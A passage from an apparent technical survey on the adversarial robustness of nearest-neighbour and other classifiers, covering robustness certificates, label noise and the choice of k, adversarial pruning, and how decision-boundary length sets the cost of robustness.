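| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

The attack distances suggest that using nine neighbours instead of one makes the classifier about 50% more robust, but the certificates suggest no improvement. Wang and colleagues call both bounds tight, but at k = 9 the attack distance is 73% larger than the certificate, so these figures don't show whether using more neighbours improves robustness.

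Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, certify the robustness of k-nearest-neighbour predictions using abstract interpretation, which Ranzato and Zanella had already used for SVMs. The certificates are valid, but the method can fail to certify an input that is robust.

In *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) remove that limitation. Their method divides the region the adversary can reach into hypercubes, then determines the possible predictions from a graph that records which training inputs can be closer to the perturbed input than others. It certifies an input if and only if no allowed perturbation changes the label. They report much higher certification rates than earlier methods, with a manageable amount of computation. The number of possible neighbour sets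 still grows rapidly with k, so certification may not be fast on datasets they didn't test.

The closest input with a different label also helps explain a prediction, because it shows the smallest change that would have led to another outcome. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies such counterfactual explanations theoretically.

### Data on a thin surface

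The results so far hold for any training set. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) add the assumption that each class lies on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Images of a rotating object would lie on such a surface, because a single angle describes each image. Most directions then lead off the surface into regions with no training data, where a neural network's decision boundary may pass very close to the surface.

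Suppose one class has training inputs at every whole number on the horizontal axis, and the other has training inputs directly above them at height 10. The Voronoi cell of the training input at (0, 0), the region closer to it than to any other training input, is only 1 wide, but it reaches up to height 5 and has no lower limit. An input on the axis that moves sideways soon enters another cell with the same label. To change the label, it must move up by 5. No boundary between the classes can stay farther than 5 from both. When training inputs cover a surface densely, their cells are similarly narrow along the surface and long in the directions perpendicular to it.

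The guarantee requires surfaces of different classes to be at least 2R apart and every point on a surface to have a training input within distance s. If s < 2(R − ε), the 1-nearest-neighbour rule correctly classifies every input within ε of the surfaces. Such an input is within ε of a point on its own class's surface, and that point is within s of a training input, which must belong to the same class because s < 2R. The input is therefore at most ε + s from a training input of its own class. Training inputs of other classes are at least 2R − ε away, which is further because s < 2(R − ε).

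Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare nearest neighbours with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label within R of each training input and nothing elsewhere. The idealised method needs a spacing of s ≤ R − ε, half the limit for nearest neighbours. For flat surfaces of k dimensions that are 2 apart, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training inputs as nearest neighbours. With k = 10 and ε = 0.5, the factor is about 135. But a real network's predictions don't become arbitrary outside the balls around its training inputs, so the result doesn't show that adversarially trained networks need this much more data.

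The sampling condition is also hard to meet for nearest neighbours, because the number of training inputs needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface, although it does not depend on the dimension of the input space. For a flat surface that measures 10 in each direction, a regular grid with s = 1 has about 50 points in two dimensions and nearly a trillion in ten. The proof also requires every label to be certain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri showed that with noisy labels, a small fixed k does not become robust however much data there is.

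In a synthetic test, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed 450 training inputs on two parallel square grids, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart in spaces of up to several hundred dimensions. Nearest neighbours classified every perturbed input correctly. Adversarially trained networks became easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew, even with 6,498 training inputs. The arrangement strongly favours nearest neighbours. Each training input sits directly opposite one from the other class, which makes the Voronoi boundary exactly the plane midway between the grids.

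Their MNIST experiment is much weaker evidence. They generated l-infinity perturbations that fooled an adversarially trained network and gave the resulting images to a nearest-neighbour classifier. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the network's accuracy was 0% and that of nearest neighbours was 78%. But the attack was designed to find the network's mistakes, not those of nearest neighbours. Wang and colleagues' exact calculation puts the robust accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST at about 73% for perturbations of only 0.1, and it can't be higher at 0.5. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell instead moved images away from neighbours in their own class and towards neighbours in other classes, the perturbed images fooled nearest neighbours but not the network.

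They observe that some of these images had started to look like digits of the new class. One would look like an 8 to most people, although the network still predicted 0 with 91% confidence. In such cases the changed prediction may be right, and counting it as an error makes nearest neighbours look less robust than it is.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) trained networks by letting the adversary move each training image anywhere within its Voronoi cell, ignoring boundaries with cells of the same class, instead of within a fixed distance. On MNIST, the resulting network had 76.3% accuracy under l-infinity attacks of size 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a network trained against perturbations of up to 0.3. Part of that difference arises because the second network's training perturbations were smaller than the attacks. Averaged over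 a range of attack sizes, accuracy was 0.81 for Voronoi training and 0.76 for a network trained with a limit of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.29 for both Voronoi training and ordinary adversarial training. All these accuracies are upper bounds, because the attacks were two simple gradient methods.

### Learned distances

Nearest neighbours often work better with a distance learned from data than with the plain l2 distance between inputs. The simplest kind multiplies inputs by a matrix A first, so that the distance between u and v is ‖A(u − v)‖₂. The triangle inequality still holds, but the certificate now limits how far Ax can move. If A stretches vectors by at most a factor of L, the certificate for x itself is

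(d_other − d_same) / (2L),

with both distances measured after multiplying by A.

The cells still have flat faces in the input space, so the exact method needs only a small change to its constraints. In the example with training inputs at (0, 1) and (3, 0), doubling the second coordinate before measuring distances reduces the exact radius at the origin from 1.265 to 0.5. Halving that coordinate instead raises the radius to about 1.453. A learned distance can therefore make a classifier more or less robust without changing its predictions on the unperturbed data.

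Many classifiers instead measure distances between the features that a neural network computes. The certificate has the same form, but L is now a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and a good bound is hard to find. The exact method no longer works, because the flat faces in feature space correspond to curved surfaces in the input space. Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack still works on these classifiers. They used it on three defences that combine nearest neighbours with a network, and found that all three could appear robust under weaker attacks, but that under this attack none was more robust than an adversarially trained network without nearest neighbours.

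## Do nearest-neighbour classifiers become more robust with more data?

A larger training set can shrink the robustness radius of a nearest-neighbour prediction. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved in 2018 that if labels are noisy and the number of neighbours k stays fixed, the radius shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even though accuracy can stay high. They also proved that increasing k fast enough with the number of training inputs, n, prevents this shrinkage.

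### Noisy labels and a fixed number of neighbours

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is positive with probability 0.9 regardless of the input. The Bayes classifier always predicts the positive label, so no perturbation changes its prediction. But about a tenth of the training inputs have negative labels, and the 1-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the negative label throughout the Voronoi cell of each one. The average distance from a random input to the nearest negative training input is about 5/n, which is 0.005 for 1,000 training inputs and 0.000005 for a million. An adversary can therefore cause a wrong prediction with a smaller perturbation, on average, as the training set grows.

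Although the robust accuracy of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to zero at every fixed perturbation size, its ordinary accuracy tends to 82%, compared with 90% for the Bayes classifier. This follows from Cover and Hart's result, which gives a limiting error of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give the limiting accuracy as 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error. This formula is exact when the noise is the same everywhere, as it is here, and a lower bound otherwise.

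Their theorem covers any fixed k. It applies at an input x if the inputs have a probability density and η is continuous near x and strictly between 0 and 1. The proof chooses a small distance ε and many separate balls within ε of x. With enough data, each ball contains at least k training inputs, so the k nearest neighbours of its centre all lie inside it, and their labels are independent of those in the other balls. If η stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the k neighbours in a ball are all positive with probability at least 0.1ᵏ, and all negative with at least the same probability. This bound is tiny for large k, but it doesn't depend on n, and we can use as many balls as we like. With enough balls and data, the k neighbours will almost certainly be all positive in one ball and all negative in another. Whatever the rule predicts at x, it predicts the other label at one of those two centres, which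 is less than ε away.

This argument depends on label noise. If all labels within reach of x and its neighbours are certain, a nearest-neighbour classifier with fixed k is robust at x once there are enough data.

### How fast must the number of neighbours grow?

With a larger k, noisy labels are less likely to form a majority. On the number line, the k nearest neighbours of any point are k consecutive training inputs, so there are about n different neighbourhoods. The table shows the average number of these with a negative majority when each label is negative with probability 0.1.

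| k | Probability of a negative majority | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 8.5 | 8,560 | 8.6 million |
| 15 | 0.000034 | 0.03 | 34 | 34,000 |
| 45 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² | about 0 | 0.000005 | 0.005 |

For any fixed k, the number of neighbourhoods with a wrong majority eventually grows in proportion to n. But the probability of a wrong majority falls exponentially as k increases, so a modest increase in k can offset a thousandfold increase in n.

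Wang and colleagues proved that k of order √(d n log n) is enough for robustness, where d is the number of dimensions. With high probability, the average label is then close to its expected value in every neighbourhood of k training inputs at once. The rule therefore agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever η is clearly above or below one half throughout the neighbourhood. As n grows, the rule has a robustness radius of at least r at nearly all the inputs where the Bayes classifier does. For accuracy alone, any k that grows without limit but more slowly than n is enough.

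The required k is impractically large. The table ignores constants and uses natural logarithms. Its first three rows use the training sets from Wang and colleagues' experiments, and the last row is hypothetical.

| Training set | n | d | √(d n log n) | d log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (two interlocking crescents) | 2,000 | 2 | 174 | 15 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 500 | 7 | 147 | 44 |
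| MNIST ones and sevens | 2,000 | 784 | 3,452 | 5,959 |
| Hypothetical | 1,000,000 | 10 | 11,754 | 138 |

For MNIST, the rule would need more neighbours than there are training images. In the hypothetical case, 11,754 neighbours are only 1.2% of the data, but they are not close together. If the inputs are uniformly distributed in a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that contains 1.2% of them has sides 64% as long as those of the full cube.

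Wang and colleagues left open whether k must grow this fast. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) later proved, in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, that k only has to grow faster than log n, with k/n still tending to zero. Their theorem uses a different notion of robust accuracy, in which the required radius varies with the input, but the key step also works for a fixed radius. The number of sets of training inputs that a ball can contain grows only like a power of n, with an exponent close to d. The probability that a set has a wrong majority falls exponentially in k, so setting k to a large enough multiple of d log n makes it unlikely that any of these sets has one, wherever η stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

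Having k grow faster than log n is also necessary for their notion of convergence. In their counterexample, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. If k is only a fixed multiple of log n, then however large n becomes, some inputs are so close to one half, where labels are nearly coin tosses, that the majority vote among their neighbours is wrong.

The last column of the table shows how much this helps. In the hypothetical case, the order of k falls from 11,754 to 138, though the constant can be large when labels are very noisy. For the MNIST training set, d log n still exceeds the number of images, so neither theorem gives a usable k.

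In practice, people use much smaller values of k. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, attacked a classifier with k = 75 on MNIST pixels. Its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 76.8% under l2 perturbations of up to 2. The accuracy of a small convolutional network fell from 98.8% to 13.6% under a different attack. Both attacks were heuristic, so the accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy. MNIST also has few doubtful labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about label noise.

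### Cleaning the training set

Wang and colleagues proposed using a large vote only to decide which training inputs to keep. Their method has two confidence parameters, Δ and δ, and a distance r:

1. For each training input, take a vote among its k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest training inputs. If the share of positive labels is within Δ of one half, treat the vote as inconclusive.
2. Mark a training input as reliable if its own label matches its vote and every training input within r has the same conclusive vote.
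3. Keep every reliable training input, and delete as few of the others as possible so that no two remaining inputs with different labels are within r of each other.
4. Run the 1-nearest-neighbour rule on the remaining inputs.

Two reliable inputs with different labels cannot be within r of each other, because each one's vote would have to match both labels. Wang and colleagues argue that dropping the reliability test and keeping the largest set that satisfies the distance rule would give an unstable set, even for large n.

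The guarantee follows from the certificate based on two distances. If x is within τ of a reliable training input, every remaining input with a different label is more than r − τ from x. Half the difference between these distances is at least r/2 − τ, so the prediction cannot change within that radius. The published theorem gives a radius of r − 2τ, which is twice as large, but the prediction can change within it. Suppose r = 0.4, and labels on the number line are positive below 0 and negative above it. Step 3 may delete all the positive inputs between −0.4 and 0, which moves the boundary to −0.2. An input just below −0.4 is then only about 0.2 from the boundary, whereas the theorem gives a radius of nearly 0.4 when τ is small.

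Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on the three training sets in the table above. They set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1, so when n was 2,000, a vote was conclusive only if at least 95% of 157 neighbours agreed. They compared the method with ordinary 1-nearest neighbour and with versions that added perturbed copies of the training inputs. One attack moved each test input straight towards the nearest training input with a different label, and another used gradients of a smooth substitute classifier. On half-moons and Abalone, the cleaned training set gave the highest accuracy at every attack size. On MNIST, it was slightly less accurate than the alternatives under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones.

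Attackers who did not know the training data and had to imitate the classifier were less successful against all the methods. The cleaned classifier again did best on half-moons and Abalone, although it was easier to imitate on Abalone. There, a kernel substitute agreed with it on 90.9% of test inputs, but agreed with ordinary 1-nearest neighbour on only 72.6%.

The largest attacks on MNIST changed images by an l2 distance of 3. Wang and colleagues say that people could no longer tell which digit some of these images showed, so higher accuracy at that distance is hard to interpret. All the attacks were heuristic, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

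### Why the Bayes classifier can be the wrong target

The large-k rule and the cleaned training set are both meant to make nearest-neighbour classification robust where the Bayes classifier is robust. But the Bayes classifier maximises ordinary accuracy, and another classifier can have much higher robust accuracy.

For example, suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 10, and the label is positive 40% of the time between 4.9 and 5.1 and 90% of the time elsewhere. The Bayes classifier predicts negative in that strip and positive outside it. If inputs can move by 1, every input between 3.9 and 6.1 can cross an edge of the strip.

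| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy at size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 89.4% | 70.2% |
| Always positive | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Ignoring the strip lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by almost 19 points. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives a more extreme case, a version of the earlier striped example with noisy labels. The Bayes classifier again has a robust accuracy of zero, while a constant classifier reaches 50%.

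Yang and colleagues, whose exact attack searches the regions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, define the best target directly. Choose a set S₊ of inputs that should robustly get the positive label and a set S₋ that should robustly get the negative one. The two sets must be at least 2r apart, because inputs in each can move by r. Among all such pairs, choose the one that maximises

P(X in S₊ and Y = +1) + P(X in S₋ and Y = −1).

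A classifier that predicts the positive label within r of S₊ and the negative label within r of S₋ has the highest possible robust accuracy at size r. Yang and colleagues call it the r-optimal classifier. With r = 0, it is the Bayes classifier. In the strip example with r = 1, S₋ is empty and S₊ contains every input.

### Adversarial pruning

Replacing the probabilities with counts of training inputs turns this definition into a training method. *Adversarial pruning* keeps the largest possible subset of the training data in which differently labelled inputs are at least 2r apart, then trains any classifier on that subset. The method does not separately test whether labels are reliable.

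Suppose the positive training inputs are at 0, 0.9 and 1.2, the negative ones are at 1.0, 3 and 4, and r = 0.25. The negative input at 1.0 is within 2r = 0.5 of two positive inputs, so deleting it alone removes both conflicts. Under the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, the boundary closest to the input at 0.9 then moves from 0.95 to 2.1, which raises that input's robustness radius from 0.05 to 1.2. In general, every remaining training input has a radius of at least r if the classifier, the pruning and the adversary all use the same distance.

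To find the subset, one draws a graph that links every two differently labelled inputs that are too close, then deletes as few inputs as possible to remove every link. With two labels, a standard matching algorithm solves this in time proportional to m√n for m links and n inputs. With three or more labels, finding the best subset is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many inputs as necessary. The guarantee still holds for a suboptimal subset, because it has the required separation, but less training data remains.

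Yang and colleagues tested pruning with r = 0.3 on nine two-class datasets, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and images reduced to 25 features. The table gives some results for 1-nearest neighbour. The radii are exact l-infinity distances, averaged over 100 correctly classified test inputs.

| Dataset | Training inputs kept | Accuracy before and after | Average radius before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
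| Cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
| Forest cover | 1,417 of 2,000 | 72.5%, 68.5% | 0.066, 0.289 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dresses and sandals | 10,477 of 12,000 | 100%, 98.0% | 0.075, 0.089 |
| Fourclass (synthetic) | 453 of 662 | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |

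Pruning raised the average radius on all nine datasets, but the averages exclude the inputs that each classifier gets wrong. On Fourclass, the radius tripled but a quarter of the test inputs became misclassified, so robust accuracy at small perturbation sizes probably fell. For T-shirts and shirts, pruning with r = 0.5 left 6,000 of the 12,000 training images, and accuracy was 49.5%, which is what one would expect from a classifier that gives every image the same label.

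The same tests are a stronger check of the 2018 method, because they use exact radii instead of heuristic attacks. That method also raised the average radius on all nine datasets, by factors of 1.05 to 4.69. Pruning matched it on four datasets and beat it on five, which Yang and colleagues attribute to pruning's better target. Adding perturbed copies to the training data lowered the average radius on eight of the nine. On every dataset, pruning also increased how far attacks had to move inputs to fool decision trees, random forests and the 3-nearest-neighbour rule, although the attacks on the last two were approximate.

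### Which rules reach the best robust accuracy?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) developed the theory that was missing for pruning. They call a method *r-consistent* if, as the training set grows, its robust accuracy at any radius slightly below r becomes at least as high as the best possible at r. The radius has to be slightly below r because, when classes are exactly 2r apart, only one boundary protects both, and a finite sample may not be enough to locate it.

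They first consider r-separated data, here meaning that differently labelled inputs are more than 2r apart. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy then exists, but an accurate training method doesn't always find it. A histogram classifier divides the space into cells and labels each by majority vote, giving empty cells a default label. Suppose half the inputs are positive and uniform between 0 and 0.25, and the other half are negative and uniform between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 gets no data, so it takes the default label, say negative. The classifier's accuracy tends to 100%, but an adversary who can move inputs by 0.1 can push every positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. Robust accuracy is therefore 80%, and more data won't improve it.

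The 2020 theorem covers rules that take a weighted vote among the training inputs. Stone's 1977 theorem gives conditions under which such rules reach the Bayes accuracy. One condition is that the weight on distant training inputs tends to zero when the rule classifies a random input X. For robust accuracy on separated data, this condition must hold at every point within reach of X, including points where no data occur. The k-nearest-neighbour rule meets the condition if k/n tends to zero, so even k = 1 works on separated data.

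Kernel rules, which weight each training input by K(distance/h), meet this condition if the width h shrinks to zero and K falls faster than any power of the distance. Suppose 10% of inputs are negative and are at −1, and 90% are positive and are at 1. With K(t) = 1/(1 + t²) and a tiny h, the weights are proportional to 1/distance². The votes balance at −0.5, where each negative input has nine times the weight of a positive one. An input at −1 therefore has a robustness radius of 0.5, however much data there is. With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary moves to 0 as h shrinks, and the radius tends to 1.

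When classes overlap, pruning the training data first makes the same rules r-consistent for every distribution with two labels, and a single neighbour is again enough. Without pruning, a fixed k fails wherever labels are noisy, as Wang and colleagues proved. The guarantee for pruning applies in the limit of infinite data and doesn't include a rate, so it can't be used to work out how many training inputs a given robust accuracy requires.

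Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested the predictions on half-moons, with l-infinity perturbations of 0.1 for noiseless data and 0.09 for noisy data. Without noise, as the training set grew, robust accuracy approached 100% for 1-nearest neighbour and 50% for the histogram. The histogram probably failed because smaller cells leave an empty cell with the default label near almost every positive input. With noisy data and pruning, robust accuracy was about 80% for 1-nearest neighbour and 70% for the histogram.

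### A required radius that varies with the input

A single robustness radius may not suit every part of a dataset. Suppose positive inputs lie in [0, 1] and [10, 11], and negative inputs lie in [1.1, 2]. The inputs at 1 and 1.1 cannot both have a robustness radius above 0.05 unless the classifier mislabels one of them, but an input at 10 could have a radius of 4. Any fixed radius r is therefore either too large near 1 or smaller than necessary near 10.

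Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's 2021 paper therefore defines a different target, the *neighbourhood preserving Bayes classifier*. It predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier where inputs can occur, and elsewhere copies the label of the nearest possible input. The required robustness region of an input x contains every point closer to x than to any possible input where the Bayes classifier predicts the other label or η is exactly one half. Its radius is half the distance from x to the nearest such input, which is 0.05 for x = 1 and 4 for x = 10.

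With these regions, robust accuracy can equal the Bayes accuracy. Another classifier with the Bayes accuracy can be more robust at some inputs, but it cannot be robust on strictly larger regions that contain all of these. The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears only because the definition requires very little robustness near the boundary. In the example with the narrow strip, the new target is the Bayes classifier, which has a robust accuracy of 70.2% at size 1, compared with 89.0% for a constant classifier. If the adversary can move every input by the same distance, the r-optimal classifier is still the right target.

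The k-nearest-neighbour rule reaches the new target for every distribution if and only if k grows faster than log n and k/n tends to zero. It needs no pruning, because large neighbourhoods average out the noise. Kernel rules need a width h that shrinks very slowly. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−t²), h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(log n), which is 0.27 for a million training inputs and 0.19 for a trillion. Histograms fail again because of their empty cells.

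A small simulation agreed with the theory. The data lay on circles of different sizes, and 20% of the labels were wrong, so the best possible accuracy was 80%. To test convergence, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri scaled down the required regions, using κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, where κ = 1 gives the full region. With an exponential kernel, robust accuracy approached 80% for all three values, more slowly for larger regions. With a polynomial kernel, ordinary accuracy seemed to converge, but robust accuracy did not and was lower for larger regions. Each figure is an average over three trials with 20 test points each, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

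## How does the shape of the boundary set the cost of robustness?

No classifier is robust at inputs right next to its decision boundary. How much this limits robustness overall depends on how many inputs lie there, and therefore on how long the boundary is and where it runs.

### Boundary length and exposed inputs

A movement of size r can flip a prediction only if the input is within r of the boundary. In two dimensions, these inputs form a strip that extends r to each side of the boundary. For small r, the boundary susceptibility probability is therefore

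B_r(h) ≈ 2r × (length of the boundary, weighted by the density of inputs along it).

If inputs are uniform on the unit square and each can be moved by up to r = 0.01, a straight boundary parallel to one side exposes 2% of inputs to a label change. Ten such lines expose 20%, provided they are more than 0.02 apart. If the inputs are not uniform and a single line runs through a region where they are a tenth as dense as average, it exposes 0.2%. In three dimensions, the boundary's area replaces its length.

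The formula fails when a boundary bends or doubles back within a distance of about r, because the strips overlap. A zigzag of total length 10 that stays within 0.001 of a straight line exposes at most 2.2% of inputs, whereas the formula gives 20%.

### Robustness as a penalty on boundary length

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, gave a geometric meaning to the part of adversarial risk that exceeds ordinary error, the probability that a prediction is correct but flippable. If A is the region where a classifier predicts the positive label, this probability is

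P(Y negative, X outside A but within r of it) + P(Y positive, X inside A but within r of its edge).

Its ratio to r tends to the density-weighted length of the boundary as r shrinks, so Bungert and colleagues call it a perimeter. Minimising adversarial risk over all classifiers is therefore the same as minimising ordinary error plus a penalty on the perimeter. This equality holds for any data and any distance, whereas the corresponding one for SVMs required data that no flat boundary separates.

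For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the unit square, and labels are negative inside a small disc and positive everywhere else. With r = 0.01, a classifier could keep the disc, shrink its radius by 0.01, or always predict positive. The table gives the adversarial risk of each choice.

| Radius of the disc | Keep | Shrink | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.19% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.03 | 0.38% | 0.25% | 0.28% |
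| 0.1 | 1.26% | 1.13% | 3.14% |

Keeping the disc is never the best choice, although only that choice makes no ordinary errors. Shrinking the disc misclassifies a thin ring of inputs, but an adversary could already flip those predictions, and the shorter boundary leaves fewer inputs outside the ring open to attack. When the radius is 0.02 or less, the adversary can flip every prediction in the shrunken disc, so erasing it works equally well.

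The perimeter also makes the problem convex. One looks for a function u with values between 0 and 1 instead of a region. The loss at a negative input is the highest value of u within distance r of it, and the loss at a positive input is 1 minus the lowest value within that distance. Bungert and colleagues proved that the minimum average loss equals the lowest possible adversarial risk, and that thresholding an optimal u at a suitable level gives an optimal classifier. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that no convex loss reliably finds the best linear classifier, because u can be any function here.

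### What happens as perturbations shrink?

When r is close to zero, the perimeter penalty is tiny, so which classifier is most robust depends mainly on ordinary error. The penalty still matters when several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) shows that, under regularity conditions, the most robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter as r shrinks to zero. Suppose inputs lie on a number line, and labels are mostly negative below 0.4, mostly positive above 0.6, and equally likely to be either in between. Every boundary between 0.4 and 0.6 gives the same ordinary error, and the penalty is smallest where inputs in that interval are sparsest.

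That result measures convergence by the volume on which two classifiers disagree. A thin spike of length 0.5 and width 0.001 has almost no area, so it could persist as r shrinks without affecting this measure much. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, ruled out such spikes by using the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the space, the Hausdorff distance between the most robust region and the Bayes region tends to zero with r. Their theorem assumes that the two classes have continuous densities and that the weighted difference between these densities has a non-zero slope wherever it crosses zero. Without the slope condition, the boundary still ends up between those of the smallest and largest Bayes regions.

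They first suppose that the most robust classifier predicts positive somewhere near the centre of a ball in which negative inputs are clearly denser. Relabelling the whole ball as negative would reduce ordinary error in proportion to the positively labelled volume inside. It would also make inputs near the ball's surface vulnerable to perturbation, and these inputs occupy a volume of order r. Since the classifier is optimal, relabelling can't improve it, so the positively labelled volume is at most of order r.

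Next, we divide the outer half of the ball into shells of width 2r. There are about 1/r shells, so at least one contains a positively labelled volume of order r² or less. Relabelling only the region that shell encloses would expose a volume of order r², so the positively labelled volume in that region must also be that small. After d rounds in d dimensions, the positive points near the centre and everything within r of them have a volume of order r^(d+1). But the points within r of a single positive point have a volume of order r^d, which is larger when r is small, so the classifier must predict negative near the centre.

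The theorem gives little information about any particular r. Morris and Murray prove a distance of order r^(1/(d+2)), which in two dimensions is about 0.32 for r = 0.01, or about a third of the width of the unit square. They expect the true order to be r.

### How rough can the boundary be?

To find the cost at a fixed r, we need to know how long the boundary can be. Zhang and colleagues derive this in their 2026 preprint from assumptions about η, the probability of a positive label. Inputs lie in the d-dimensional unit cube and can move an l2 distance of at most r.

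The first assumption is that η has smoothness βⱼ in coordinate j. If βⱼ is at most 1, moving by t along that coordinate changes η by at most L|t|^βⱼ. If βⱼ is larger, let m be the largest whole number below βⱼ. The first m derivatives along the coordinate are at most L in size, and the m-th derivative changes by at most L|t|^(βⱼ − m). With βⱼ = ½, η can rise as steeply as a square root does at zero. With βⱼ = 2, its slope along the coordinate can change by at most L|t|. The assumption allows smoothness to differ between coordinates because experiments on image classifiers have found that sensitivity to perturbations depends strongly on direction.

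The second is the low-noise condition, P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for every t > 0. The third is that the density of inputs stays between two positive constants throughout the cube, so the boundary cannot pass through an empty region.

Finally, the smoothness limits how large α can be. The product αβ̄ can be at most d, where the average smoothness β̄ is the harmonic mean d/(1/β₁ + … + 1/β_d). Also, α min(1, maxⱼ βⱼ) can be at most 1. If the smoothness is the same in every coordinate and α exceeds this second limit, η cannot cross one half inside the cube, so one label is best everywhere and perturbations do not increase the error.

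These assumptions limit how often η can cross one half. Suppose it crosses repeatedly, in stretches of width s. With smoothness β, it stays within about s^β of one half on these stretches, so the low-noise condition limits their total probability to order s^(αβ). Each stretch has probability about s, so there can be at most about s^(αβ − 1) of them. If αβ is less than 1, this bound grows as s shrinks, and the boundary can consist of very many pieces. If αβ is greater than 1, the bound shrinks to zero with s, which rules out such rapid swings at small scales.

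### The optimal rate

Zhang and colleagues calculate the smallest expected adversarial excess risk that any training method can guarantee over all distributions that satisfy the assumptions. They measure the excess over the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. With n training inputs, and up to constant factors, it equals

n^(−β̄(1+α)/(2β̄+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the cost of learning from limited data, and it depends on the average smoothness β̄. The second is the cost of the adversary. It depends only on α and on β_min, the smoothness of the least smooth coordinate:

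- ψ(r) = r^(β_min(1+α)/(β_min+1)) if αβ_min < 1
- ψ(r) = r log(e/r) if αβ_min = 1 and β_min > 1
- ψ(r) = r in the remaining cases.

The table gives an example of each, ignoring constants. The last row requires at least two dimensions.

| β_min | α | ψ(r) | r = 0.01 | r = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | r^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.000032 |
| 2 | ½ | r log(e/r) | 0.056 | 0.000015 |
| 2 | 1 | r | 0.010 | 0.000001 |

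Because the constants are missing, the order of the first two rows at r = 0.01 is not meaningful. The useful comparison is how fast each cost falls as r shrinks. Halving r halves the cost in the last row but cuts it by only about 40% in the first.

Extra smoothness in the other coordinates doesn't reduce the order of the adversarial term. Suppose α = ½, n = 10,000 and r = 0.01, and η has smoothness ½ in one coordinate and 2 in another. The statistical term is about 0.046 and the adversarial term is 0.1. Raising the smoothness in the second coordinate from 2 to 10 lowers the statistical term to about 0.034 but leaves the adversarial term at 0.1.

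More data doesn't reduce the adversarial term either. In the worst case, every classifier has an excess risk of this order, even one built with exact knowledge of the distribution. In one dimension with β = 1 and α = ½, the statistical term is n^(−1/2), or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. The adversarial term reaches 0.01 at r ≈ 0.002, and for larger perturbations additional data helps little. These are worst cases over a broad class, so a distribution with one short boundary can have a much lower excess risk.

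Dohmatob's guarantees for linear classifiers look more favourable. Under a stronger smoothness condition, they match the best rate achievable without an adversary, whatever the size of the perturbations. But he measures only the excess error over the most robust linear classifier, which leaves out the error that robustness makes unavoidable. The guarantees also cover only flat boundaries, which can't have many pieces.

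Assuming a worst-case adversary also makes the perturbation term larger. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Xing, Song and Cheng of random perturbations and of an attack based on the true η, neither of which depends on the fitted classifier. In that analysis the perturbation term is r^(β(1+α)) for β up to 1. With β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.01, it is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for the worst-case adversary. An adversary who knows the fitted boundary can exploit all of it, including any spurious pieces.

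### Erase or retain

To show that no classifier can do better, Zhang and colleagues construct distributions in which η depends on a single coordinate. Each of many separate intervals has one part where η is about s^β above one half and another where it is about s^β below, both with width of order s.

A classifier has two options on such an interval. It can erase the detail by predicting one label throughout, in which case it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on one of the parts. This costs ordinary accuracy of order s × s^β = s^(β+1). Or it can retain the detail by predicting both labels. The interval then contains a piece of boundary, which exposes a share of inputs of order r. Whichever it chooses, the interval adds at least about

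min( s^(β+1), r )

to the adversarial excess risk.

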